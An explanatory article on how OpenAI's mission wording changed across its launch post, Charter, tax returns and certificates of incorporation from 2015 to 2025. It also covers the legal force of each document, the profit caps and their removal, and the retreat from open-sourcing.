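# How OpenAI's mission statement and Charter were reworded, 2015 to 2025

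## The documents that state OpenAI's mission

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company controlled by a charity and best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Earlier versions of the mission were longer and promised other things. OpenAI put them in a launch announcement, a set of principles, yearly tax returns, and the certificates of incorporation of two corporations. The effect of a rewording depends partly on the document in which it appeared. An attorney general can take the charity's directors to court over a sentence in its certificate, while a sentence in an announcement has no such force by itself.

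OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation, OpenAI, Inc., which its founders registered in Delaware and ran from California. In 2019 it created a capped-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, and investors could earn only up to a set multiple of their investment. Anything above that cap belonged to the nonprofit. The legal scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) say the arrangement was designed to keep the charitable purposes first and to protect the tax exemption.

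In October 2025 the capped-profit company became a public benefit corporation (PBC), OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC is a for-profit company whose certificate names a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints all of the PBC's directors and held 26% of the shares at closing, worth about $130 billion; Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors held the remaining 47%.

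OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, would instead have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for a change, and by May 2025 OpenAI (2025) was assuring California's attorney general in a letter that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the company. The attorneys general then set their conditions for not opposing the deal in the two restructuring agreements, California's memorandum of understanding and Delaware's statement of no objection.

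### Charitable purpose and the attorneys general

A charity cannot change its activities as freely as an ordinary company can. Its certificate of incorporation states a charitable purpose, which limits what the directors may do with the money and the organisation. OpenAI's first certificate "irrevocably dedicated" the nonprofit's property to the stated purposes and barred any private person from benefiting from its income or assets.

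Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of law professors, former OpenAI employees and nonprofit groups, opposed the restructuring in an open letter whose legal argument relied mainly on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware decision. Under that decision, those who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An act that clearly threatens the purpose is outside the corporation's powers and, on the coalition's reading, remains so even if directors with no personal stake approve it.

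A charity has no shareholders to object when its directors stray from its purpose, so the law gives that job to the state. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California also has authority because OpenAI operates there. The California Attorney General (2025) cited a state statute that gives him primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and ensuring that charities comply with their articles. The statute covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California.

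Not for Private Gain noted that courts in both states interpret a certificate much as they interpret a contract. Delaware judges apply the plain meaning and consider outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous. California judges admit such evidence more readily, provided the words can have the meaning it is offered to support. Courts may therefore use announcements and principles that nobody can enforce directly as evidence of what an unclear purpose clause meant.

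### The documents in turn

Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and "the OpenAI team" signed the launch post of 11 December 2015, the first public statement of OpenAI's goal. Conn (2015) reprinted it the same day in *OpenAI Announced*. The goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free of any need to make money. The post was an announcement, not a legal document, so OpenAI could change the wording at any time, but it reused the text for several years. When the nonprofit registered with California's charity registry in August 2017, it repeated most of the launch wording in the description of its main activity, and its president signed the form under penalty of perjury.

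OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) came with a copy of the nonprofit's first certificate of incorporation, which Jonathan Levy had signed and filed on 8 December 2015, three days before the launch post. The certificate's purpose clause is drier than the post and differs from it in substance. Under the clause, the corporation exists to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", and does not operate for anyone's private gain. The technology "will benefit the public", and the corporation will try to open-source it "when applicable". The clause does not contain the words "humanity", "safe" or "general intelligence". The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) granted the nonprofit tax exemption in November 2016, effective from the day of incorporation.

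Changing this certificate took very few people. The bylaws of January 2016 gave the corporation's members a vote on any amendment and made the directors the only members. (The certificate provides that the corporation has no members, but this makes little practical difference because the directors decide either way.) The board could have one to seven directors, and the bylaws required only a majority of those present at a meeting with a quorum, unless the certificate or Delaware law demanded more. The 2017 registration names three directors: Christopher Clark, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Donations already received are harder to redirect. *Not for Private Gain*, which put donations to the nonprofit at $130.5 million, cited the rule that a charity must use contributions for the purposes for which it received them.

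The Charter followed in April 2018. OpenAI wrote it after taking comments from people inside and outside the organisation. It consists of a mission sentence and four sets of principles, on broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and the Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Despite its name, the Charter is not a corporate charter in the legal sense. It has no amendment procedure and gives nobody a right to enforce it.

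Contracts gave the Charter some binding force. When OpenAI created the capped-profit company, it announced that all investors and employees signed agreements putting the obligation to the Charter first, even at the expense of their own stakes. One surviving example is OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the operating agreement of an affiliate. Its cover warns members that the duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit. Such terms protected OpenAI from its own investors but gave the public no grounds to sue.

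The restructuring agreements partly restored the Charter's standing. The memorandum with the California Attorney General obliges the PBC to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission, and the Delaware Department of Justice lists use of those principles among its own conditions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) welcomed this but cautioned that the Charter's best-known promise, to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that nears AGI first, does not legally bind the PBC because it is not in the PBC's certificate. The California memorandum also lists the corporate changes that require the nonprofit's approval and those that require advance notice to the attorney general, but revising the Charter is on neither list.

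OpenAI's nonprofit also states its mission in Form 990, the tax return that US charities file with the IRS each year. One field is labelled "Briefly describe the organization's mission or most significant activities". An outside accounting firm prepared the returns for 2020, 2023 and 2024, but the answer is the nonprofit's own, and it can write a new one each year without a board vote or a regulator's consent. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) extracted and compared the answers for 2016 to 2024. He thinks the field has "actual legal weight" because the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. His point is fair, but the return does not define the nonprofit's purpose. In the California memorandum, the nonprofit's board undertakes to carry out its charitable purpose "in accordance with its Certificate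 of Incorporation", with no mention of the tax returns.

OpenAI filed its return for 2024 under the name "OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc", which the nonprofit adopted only in October 2025, and the return became public that November. Its mission statement therefore covers a year before the restructuring but reached the IRS around the time the restructuring closed. A charity that reports by calendar year can extend its deadline to the following November, so the return for 2025 is due in November 2026 at the latest.

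The nonprofit changed its purpose clause in an amended certificate of incorporation, which Not for Private Gain dates to 23 April 2020. The paper quotes two fragments of the new clause, which say that the purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", as opposed to "the private gain of any person". The clause probably contains more, because the Delaware Department of Justice, paraphrasing the mission in 2025, added that it includes "the safe development and distribution of such technology". However, a paraphrase in a press release is weak evidence for exact words. The department also dated the AGI mission to the 2015 incorporation, but that year's certificate does not support this. The attorneys general can enforce the amended certificate as they could the original. In the memorandum, OpenAI agreed that the mission in the amended certificate would remain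 the nonprofit's mission "as of the Recapitalization".

OpenAI filed the last of the documents, the PBC's certificate of incorporation, on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general had negotiated some of its terms. The certificate adopts the nonprofit's mission as the company's public benefit. The PBC cannot change the article that states this without the nonprofit's prior written approval, for as long as the nonprofit holds a special class of shares. The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents. In an ordinary PBC, only shareholders can sue if the company neglects its public benefit. Here the attorneys general can also act, through their authority over the nonprofit and through the restructuring agreements. Disputes under the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The PBC must also report publicly each year on its progress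 toward the mission. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in September 2026 that the first report would soon be due.

### The wordings by date

The tax return excerpts below follow Willison's transcription. Willison lists no edits for 2017 or 2019 and found none for 2023. Fortune (2026) printed a similar year-by-year comparison. Each return is listed under the year it covers.

| Date or year covered | Document | Wording |
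| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 December 2015 | Nonprofit's first certificate | "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology"; "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" |
| 11 December 2015 | Launch post | "advance digital intelligence"; "benefit humanity as a whole"; "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| 2016 | Form 990 | "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole"; "help the world build safe AI technology"; "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
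| August 2017 | California registration | "advance digital intelligence"; "help the world build safe AI technology"; "openly share its plans and capabilities" |
| April 2018 | Charter | "ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI)" … "benefits all of humanity" |
| 2018 | Form 990 | "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole"; "help the world build safe AI technology" |
| 23 April 2020 | Nonprofit's amended certificate | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
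| 2020 | Form 990 | "most likely to benefit humanity"; "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| 2021 | Form 990 | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence"; "benefits humanity"; "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 and 2023 | Form 990 | "safely benefits humanity"; "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| April 2023 | Aestas operating agreement | "ensuring that safe artificial general intelligence is developed" |
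| 2024 | Form 990 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
| 28 October 2025 | PBC's certificate | Mission "identical to that of the NFP" (the nonprofit), in the words of the California memorandum |

The table includes at least two versions of the mission that were in use at the same time for years. The AGI sentence was in the Charter from April 2018 and in the nonprofit's certificate from April 2020, while the tax returns used wording adapted from the 2015 statement through 2023. For six years in a row, the nonprofit therefore gave the IRS a different mission from the one in its Charter, and for the last four of those years it also differed from the one in its certificate.

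OpenAI's tax return for 2024 drew most of the press attention. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that it had removed "safely" from the mission, among other changes, and he connected the new wording with the company's turn toward profit. The deletions were new, but OpenAI had published the remaining sentence in 2018, and the nonprofit had been legally bound by it since 2020. A reader relying only on the tax returns would date OpenAI's adoption of the AGI mission six years too late.

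### Three grades of change

A binding change alters what an enforceable document requires or permits. The clearest example is the amendment of April 2020, which replaced the clause that the attorneys general can enforce against the nonprofit's directors. Later copying the same sentence into a tax return did not change that clause, so the same words can make a binding change in one document and a lesser change in another.

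A change of public commitment alters a promise that outsiders can use to judge OpenAI's conduct, whether or not anyone could sue over it. If OpenAI deleted the Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival close to AGI, the PBC's certificate would not change, but critics would lose a standard they can now use to judge the company.

A change of expression alters the wording but not the legal duties or the promises. In the return for 2020, for example, "We think" became "OpenAI believes".

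## The promise to be free of financial return

In its December 2015 launch post, OpenAI (2015) said it would advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It explained that because its research was "free from financial obligations", it could "better focus on a positive human impact". The founders added that as a nonprofit they aimed "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders".

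The phrase may have simply described OpenAI's finances in 2015. Its donors, who did not expect their money back, had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. If the phrase was only a description, OpenAI did not break a promise by taking on investors, though the phrase stopped being true.

The phrase can also be read as a commitment that the prospect of returns will not affect OpenAI's research, even if its finances change. Under this reading, OpenAI could accept investors as long as they had no influence over what it built or when it released it.

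The post supports both readings. "Free from financial obligations" is in the present tense and describes a situation. The sentence about shareholders states an aim, and the founders also hoped to grow an institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of "its own self-interest". Neither reading rules out earning money, because the phrase is about a *need* for returns. The phrase concerns the influence of money on the work, unlike the rule against private gain in the nonprofit's first certificate, which limits who may receive the charity's money.

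OpenAI left the phrase out of the Charter, which it published in April 2018, eleven months before it announced that it had investors. In the Charter, OpenAI said it expected to need to "marshal substantial resources" and, in the same sentence, promised to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit.

### The capped-profit company

Donations had fallen well short of the $1 billion announced in the launch post. In a post arguing for a new corporate structure, OpenAI (2024) counted $137 million in cash donations, plus computing credits and discounts. By 2019, it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion.

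OpenAI (2019) announced the capped-profit company that March. It negotiated the cap in advance with each investor and employee. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the cap. One was to share the benefits of AGI with the public. It gave the other in a 2023 statement of its plans for AGI: to remove the incentive "to attempt to capture value without bound", which could lead it to release something catastrophically dangerous. By OpenAI's own account, the cap was partly a way to keep the 2015 commitment after it took investors' money.

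The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. TechCrunch used the same example on the day of the announcement to show how much an investor could make before the cap took effect. The table compares outcomes at three levels of success.

| Total return on a $10 million stake | Investor receives, with the cap | Nonprofit receives from the excess | Investor receives, without a cap |
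| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | $50 million | nothing | $50 million |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing | $1 billion |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion |

Until its returns reached $1 billion, this investor had the same financial interest in OpenAI's growth as an ordinary shareholder. The cap mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable. OpenAI said it expected this, predicting in its 2019 announcement that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees.

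### The caps for later investors

The cap of 100 times the investment is well documented for the first round, whose investors included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. Fortune (2024) applies it specifically to "the initial round of investors". Other accounts apply it more widely. Ebrahim writes that Microsoft's share of future profits was capped at 100 times its initial investment (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*).

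That is probably wrong. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft was not part of the initial round and that later investors would have different caps. OpenAI had already said in March that it expected lower multiples in later rounds. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". This evidence is second-hand and concerns new investments at that time, so it does not establish what Microsoft agreed to in 2019. Microsoft's multiple is not public, and Not For Private Gain complained in November 2025 that OpenAI had never disclosed the details of its caps.

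Ebrahim puts Microsoft's total investment at $13.8 billion, so a cap of 100 times would be $1.38 trillion, and a cap of nine times would be about $124 billion. At the restructuring, Fortune (2025) valued Microsoft's new stake at around $135 billion, nearly ten times what it had invested. If a single-digit cap had applied to all of Microsoft's investment, the new stake would have been worth more than Microsoft could ever have collected under the old terms, and the nonprofit would have been entitled to any returns above the cap. With a cap of 100 times, Microsoft would still have been far below its limit.

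### The warning to investors

OpenAI also told investors not to count on any return. The cover sheet of the 2019 partnership agreement said it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI quoted this warning in the California version of its 2020 tax return. The cover sheet of a successor company's agreement added that it might be hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI.

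Under the terms behind the warning, the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to try. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, that the company could put all of its cash flow back into research without owing investors anything.

These terms are the best evidence that OpenAI tried to keep the 2015 commitment after 2019. Investors had no contractual right to insist on shorter delays for safety work or earlier product releases. But the terms covered what OpenAI owed its existing investors. It still needed to attract new ones, who would look at its prospects of making money before investing the next billion dollars.

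### Five more tax returns

The phrase stayed in the nonprofit's tax returns for 2019 to 2023, all years in which the capped-profit company existed. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 describes the mission as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" on its first page. On the next page, the nonprofit lists its research accomplishments "through its control of OpenAI, L.P., a capped-profit company", including the language model GPT-3 and an interface that let selected developers build it into their own apps.

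OpenAI later gave a different account of that year. It wrote in its December 2024 post that by 2020, to raise more capital, "we needed to demonstrate that our technology could generate revenue before reaching AGI". It therefore built its first product, presumably the interface described in the return. The need for revenue, if not yet for profit, affected what OpenAI built.

The tax returns can be defended on the grounds that they describe the nonprofit, which had no investors of its own, and that the partnership had no legal duty to make a profit. OpenAI told the IRS in its return for 2021 that it had required the partnership agreement to give "priority to exempt purposes over maximizing profits". The phrase was still accurate if "need" means a legal obligation. The defence is weaker if "need" has its ordinary meaning, particularly since the nonprofit was claiming the partnership's research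 as its own accomplishment.

The return for 2023 is harder to defend. Altman signed it on 13 November 2024, with the phrase still in it. OpenAI also raised $6.6 billion in late 2024. According to Ebrahim, the terms would turn that money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without profit caps. Six weeks after Altman signed, OpenAI used the past tense in its December post, writing that "Our stated goal was" to advance digital intelligence free of any need for financial return.

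The phrase disappeared from OpenAI's tax return for 2024, along with most of the old mission statement. Altman signed that return on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after the restructuring removed the caps.

### What replaced the cap

OpenAI argued that the caps were keeping investors away. Its lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had turned down recent funding rounds because the company could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". Those who did invest had made their funding conditional on the company changing its structure.

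In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. A shareholder whose $10 million stake grows to $3 billion now keeps all of it. The nonprofit receives nothing from that stake and gains only through its own 26% of the shares.

According to Not For Private Gain's comparison, the nonprofit's stake under the old structure was about 2% of the equity (a figure from 2023 press reports) plus the right to all profits above the caps. The 26% looks like a large gain only if that right was worth little.

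A simplified calculation shows when the nonprofit comes out ahead. Let C be the most that all capped investors and employees could have received, and V the total that the business eventually pays out. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received V − C once V exceeded C. Under the new terms it receives 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when V is about 1.35 times C. If the caps added up to $1 trillion, for example, the new terms would be better for the nonprofit up to a total of about $1.35 trillion. At $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new ones. (This leaves out the nonprofit's small capped stake, any dilution of its shares, and the warrant described below.)

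So the nonprofit gains if OpenAI is moderately successful and loses if it is extremely successful, which is the case OpenAI had designed the caps for. Nobody outside the company can say where the dividing line falls, because the total of the caps is not public.

The nonprofit does benefit sooner, because it can sell or borrow against its shares now instead of waiting for profits above the caps. Not For Private Gain acknowledged in September 2026 that the equity lets the nonprofit start spending earlier, and valued the stake at close to $200 billion.

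But new investment reduces the nonprofit's percentage. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares at that price, those shares would make up about 14% of the company and reduce a 26% stake to about 22%, worth roughly $190 billion.

The nonprofit also holds a warrant, which OpenAI says will give it "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold "after 15 years". The stake's initial value of $130 billion implies a company valuation of about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would bring that to around $5 trillion, before counting any new shares. The warrant therefore makes up for some of the returns from extreme success that it gave up, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the nonprofit would receive.

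The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model, and Not For Private Gain is concerned that the warrant's target gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed over caution. How strong this objection is depends on the warrant's terms. The coalition describes the target as a tenfold rise within 15 years, which would reward reaching it in time. If OpenAI's "after 15 years" means that only the price at the end of the period counts, there is less reason to hurry. Either way, the nonprofit has a large financial interest in the share price of a company it is supposed to restrain when necessary.

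### A promise or a means to an end

Ebrahim calls the deleted phrase about financial return a commitment, and thinks its removal, together with that of "safely", signals that OpenAI now ranks profits above the safety of its products. Willison joked that OpenAI could "finally start focusing on that need to generate financial returns". OpenAI had been working to attract investors since 2019, although both reactions make the deletion sound like the turning point.

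Ebrahim also argues that by holding only 26% of the shares, the nonprofit has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. This confuses ownership with control, because the nonprofit's power to appoint the company's directors does not depend on how much of the common stock it owns.

The coalition Not For Private Gain based its case on OpenAI's nonprofit structure, arguing in *An Open Letter* that the founders chose it because they thought the public would be harmed if a company with profit motives developed AGI. On this view, the commercial subsidiary was acceptable as a way to pay for the mission, so long as the mission came first. In its November 2025 statement, the coalition wrote that it was sad to see commercial goals "elevated from means to end".

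OpenAI says the phrase described a method for reaching a goal, and that the method stopped working. "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity", it wrote in December 2024. According to its May 2025 letter, the founders had expected donations to be enough, but the computing power needed for advanced models grew too quickly. GPT-3, from 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much as GPT-1 had two years earlier. OpenAI argued that if it had not taken on investors, companies with no charitable purpose would have overtaken it.

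The grammar of the 2015 sentence supports OpenAI's reading. The goal was to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, and the words about financial return describe how OpenAI would pursue it. But an organisation can also make promises about its methods, and the founders had explained that this one mattered because freedom from financial obligations would help them focus on doing good. OpenAI's later argument shows that it could no longer afford this freedom, but not that the founders were wrong about what would happen without it.

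The May 2025 letter avoids that problem by not quoting the phrase. Like the Delaware Department of Justice, it wrongly dates the AGI mission to 2015. But it says that OpenAI grew out of a conversation about developing AGI for humanity, "not private profit", so even OpenAI's own defence presents the concern about profit as part of the original idea.

The disagreement is about whether OpenAI can do more good by taking investors' money to stay at the front of the field, or by remaining free of investors and risking irrelevance. In 2015, the founders thought donations would let OpenAI stay at the front without investors.

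### When the promise ended

The phrase stopped being accurate in 2019, or in 2020 at the latest, when OpenAI needed revenue to raise more capital. The commitment behind it survived in a weaker form. OpenAI had publicly committed to having no shareholders, and now it committed to limiting, by contract, what shareholders could earn and demand.

The decisive change came in October 2025, when a binding restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns and ended the general rule that the mission comes before profit. Not For Private Gain had pointed out in May 2025 that this rule existed only because OpenAI had put it in the subsidiary's operating agreement. Directors of the new company must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, but on other issues they may weigh it against shareholders' interests.

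The first round's cap of 100 times was so high that it would have had no effect on most decisions, so for that round it is reasonable to argue that OpenAI had already given up the commitment in 2019. The argument is less convincing for later investors if their caps really were in single digits, and it overlooks the mission-first rule, which applied however much the company earned.

The deletion in November 2025 changed OpenAI's public commitment, though not anyone's legal rights, because until then anyone could hold the company to a sentence that its chief executive had signed under penalty of perjury a year earlier. The sentence had been doubtful for several years, so removing it made the tax return more accurate.

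## The promise to publish and share

In the launch post, the founders said they aimed to build "value for everyone rather than shareholders." OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and it would share any patents with the world. The founders also said they would "freely collaborate" with other institutions and expected to work with companies on new technologies.

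These promises are narrower than they sound. OpenAI could encourage publication and still decide against publishing a particular piece of work. The promise to share patents is firmer, but it does not cover methods that OpenAI keeps secret, since those are not patented. The founders did not promise to release trained models. Even so, the pledge set OpenAI apart at the time. On launch day, Fortune (2015) contrasted it with research that often appeared in papers but was "ultimately guided by commercial interests".

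The nonprofit's first certificate of incorporation, filed three days earlier, contains a legal version of the promise, that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Open-sourcing software means publishing its code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The clause required only an attempt and did not specify how much of the technology OpenAI had to try to release. The certificate does not define "when applicable".

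OpenAI described openness as a hope in its filings with regulators. In its tax return for 2016, which Willison transcribed, the nonprofit wrote that it was trying to build AI "as part of a larger community" and wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". It used nearly the same words in its California registration of August 2017.

OpenAI stated its clearest early rule about secrecy on an undated "About" page, probably from 2017. "We will not keep information private for private benefit", it wrote, but in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private "when there are safety concerns". This rule allowed OpenAI to withhold work for safety but not for profit.

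### Sutskever's email of January 2016

Three weeks after the launch post, two of the founders privately agreed that OpenAI would become less open. Their exchange became public during the dispute over Musk's lawsuit, in which he called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024).

Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the email chain. On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to a blog post, *Should AI Be Open?*, and asked for counter-arguments.

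Sutskever summarised the blog post's argument in the same chain and did not dispute it. The argument depends on two assumptions, that there will be a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes very quickly from modest to overwhelming ability, and that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. If both are true, a laboratory that open-sources everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe system.

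Sutskever thought OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI. He read the company's name as a promise that everyone would benefit from AI once it was built, and thought it "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" the same day. Altman and Brockman were copied in, but the published email chain contains no reply from either.

OpenAI (2024) used the exchange in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* to argue that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The post's main text ends its quotation from Sutskever just before a parenthesis in which he called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term" for recruitment. The omitted words support OpenAI's claim that he saw openness as temporary, but they are also embarrassing because they suggest that OpenAI's public enthusiasm for sharing was partly a way to attract staff.

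The email is good evidence that Sutskever and Musk never expected OpenAI to share all of its science indefinitely. It is weaker evidence about Altman and Brockman, who received Musk's reply but may not have agreed with it. Not for Private Gain quotes a May 2015 email in which Altman proposed to Musk that "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit". This could mean either publishing the technology or holding it on the public's behalf.

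The email is only a partial defence of OpenAI. Donors and regulators could not have known about it, and for more than a year and a half afterwards OpenAI kept telling regulators that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. Sutskever also argued for secrecy only on grounds of danger, and did not write that OpenAI could withhold its science to protect a commercial lead.

### From open-sourcing to distributing

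OpenAI made a milder version of Sutskever's view public in its April 2018 Charter. In it, OpenAI committed to "providing public goods" that help society on the way to AGI. At the time, these included "publishing most of our AI research", but OpenAI expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. Like the "About" page, the Charter gives no commercial reason for publishing less.

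The nonprofit then dropped the sentence about the larger community and open sharing from its tax return for 2018. It cannot have filed that return before 2019, so it did so well after OpenAI announced in the Charter that it would publish less. The return still included the aim of distributing AI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible.

OpenAI changed the certificate in April 2020. *Not for Private Gain* quotes only fragments of the new purpose clause. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent to California's attorney general, reproduces most of the clause from a court brief by Delaware's attorney general. The table compares the sentences about sharing.

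| Element | 2015 certificate | 2020 certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General promise | "The resulting technology will benefit the public" | "The resulting technology will benefit the public" |
| What the corporation will do | "seek to open source technology" | "seek to distribute it" |
| Qualifier | "for the public benefit when applicable" | "for the public benefit when applicable" |

In the amended certificate, OpenAI replaced the commitment to open-source technology with one to "distribute it", but kept the rest of the sentence, including the qualifier. "Distribute" covers open-sourcing, but it also covers selling access to a model that stays on OpenAI's own computers. The new wording is arguably broader in one respect, because "it" refers to the resulting technology as a whole, whereas OpenAI could have satisfied the old clause by open-sourcing only some of its technology.

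Another sentence of the new clause allowed the nonprofit to support efforts to "safely develop and distribute such technology and its associated benefits". Delaware's Department of Justice evidently took the phrase "safe development and distribution" from this sentence when it summarized the mission in Delaware News (2025). The department left out open source because the certificate no longer mentioned it by then.

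### What OpenAI released and what it kept

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, is the best test of the original clause because the open-source wording was still in force. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full one, citing the risk that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It also quoted the Charter's forecast that OpenAI would publish less. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics thought the initial caution was excessive, but the episode fits the defenders' account well because OpenAI gave a safety reason for the delay and ended the delay when the evidence did not support that reason.

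OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3 but did not release the model. In June 2020, about seven weeks after amending the certificate, it announced an interface that let selected developers build GPT-3 into their apps. According to the nonprofit's tax return for 2020, OpenAI reviewed every app before it went live. The only open-source work the return listed as an accomplishment was the final project of trainees on a scholarship programme.

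OpenAI listed three reasons at the time for offering an interface instead of open-sourcing GPT-3. The first was commercial, since selling access would help pay for its research. The second was that most developers could not afford to run so large a model themselves. The third was that OpenAI could cut off users who misused it, which is a real advantage for safety because nobody can recall a model once it is open-sourced.

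In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld much of the science as well, including the model's size and design, the computing power behind it, and how the company had assembled the training data. OpenAI gave competition and safety as reasons. Sutskever told The Verge that week that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly, and that competition was for the moment a more pressing reason for secrecy than safety.

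That admission is the best evidence against the claim that OpenAI became less open only to protect the public. OpenAI argued in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to be effective, so a defender could answer that a competitive lead also serves the mission. But this reasoning would excuse nearly any trade secret, and the promise on the "About" page would then forbid almost nothing.

OpenAI partly reversed course in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under a permissive licence. Anyone can download the numbers an open-weight model learned in training and run or modify the model, but the developer may keep the training data private, as OpenAI did. In January 2025, Altman had said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, but added that not everyone at the company agreed.

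Before releasing the models, OpenAI trained a version of the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI could therefore test model by model whether open release was unsafe. The result does not apply to OpenAI's more capable models, which may well be too dangerous to release this way.

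As of October 2026, OpenAI still keeps the weights of its leading models private and offers access through ChatGPT and paid interfaces. It has done more to honour the Charter's promise about safety research. Its researchers post early ideas and notes, as well as more technical work, on a blog for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. They say in the blog's introduction, *Hello World*, that the aim is to share work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published".

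In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI described "publishing most of our AI research" as its practice "today", and that wording is still on its website. Outsiders cannot check whether the claim is true, because they do not know how much research OpenAI does. The claim is hard to reconcile with the GPT-4 report unless "most" refers to the number of papers and not their importance.

### A founding term or a conditional one

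OpenAI's 2015 launch post presented publishing as a method, like working without a need for financial return. But the founders also put open-sourcing in the certificate's purpose clause, next to the promise that the technology would benefit the public. An article in Claims Journal (2026) treats openness as part of the purpose itself, describing OpenAI's original purpose as benefiting society "by making its findings public and royalty-free". The 2015 wording does not quite support that description.

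The petitioners call the 2020 amendment "an illegal diversion" of charitable assets. They concede that open-source AI raises legitimate worries, but say OpenAI made the change to increase profits and benefit investors. They also cite *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County*, a 1953 California decision, to argue that OpenAI could not use assets donated before the amendment, or products it had developed with them, for the new purpose.

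A good deal of money depends on that argument. The nonprofit reported $33.6 million in contributions for 2019 and $2.7 million for 2020, so it probably received most of its donations while the open-source clause was in force. Those donations helped pay for research that OpenAI used to build its later models, and its products are worth far more than the donations.

OpenAI replied in its May 2025 letter that the petition "advances serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles. The attorneys general did not restore the old clause. In October 2025, California's attorney general accepted the amended certificate as the statement of the nonprofit's mission in a settlement, which is not a court ruling that the amendment was lawful.

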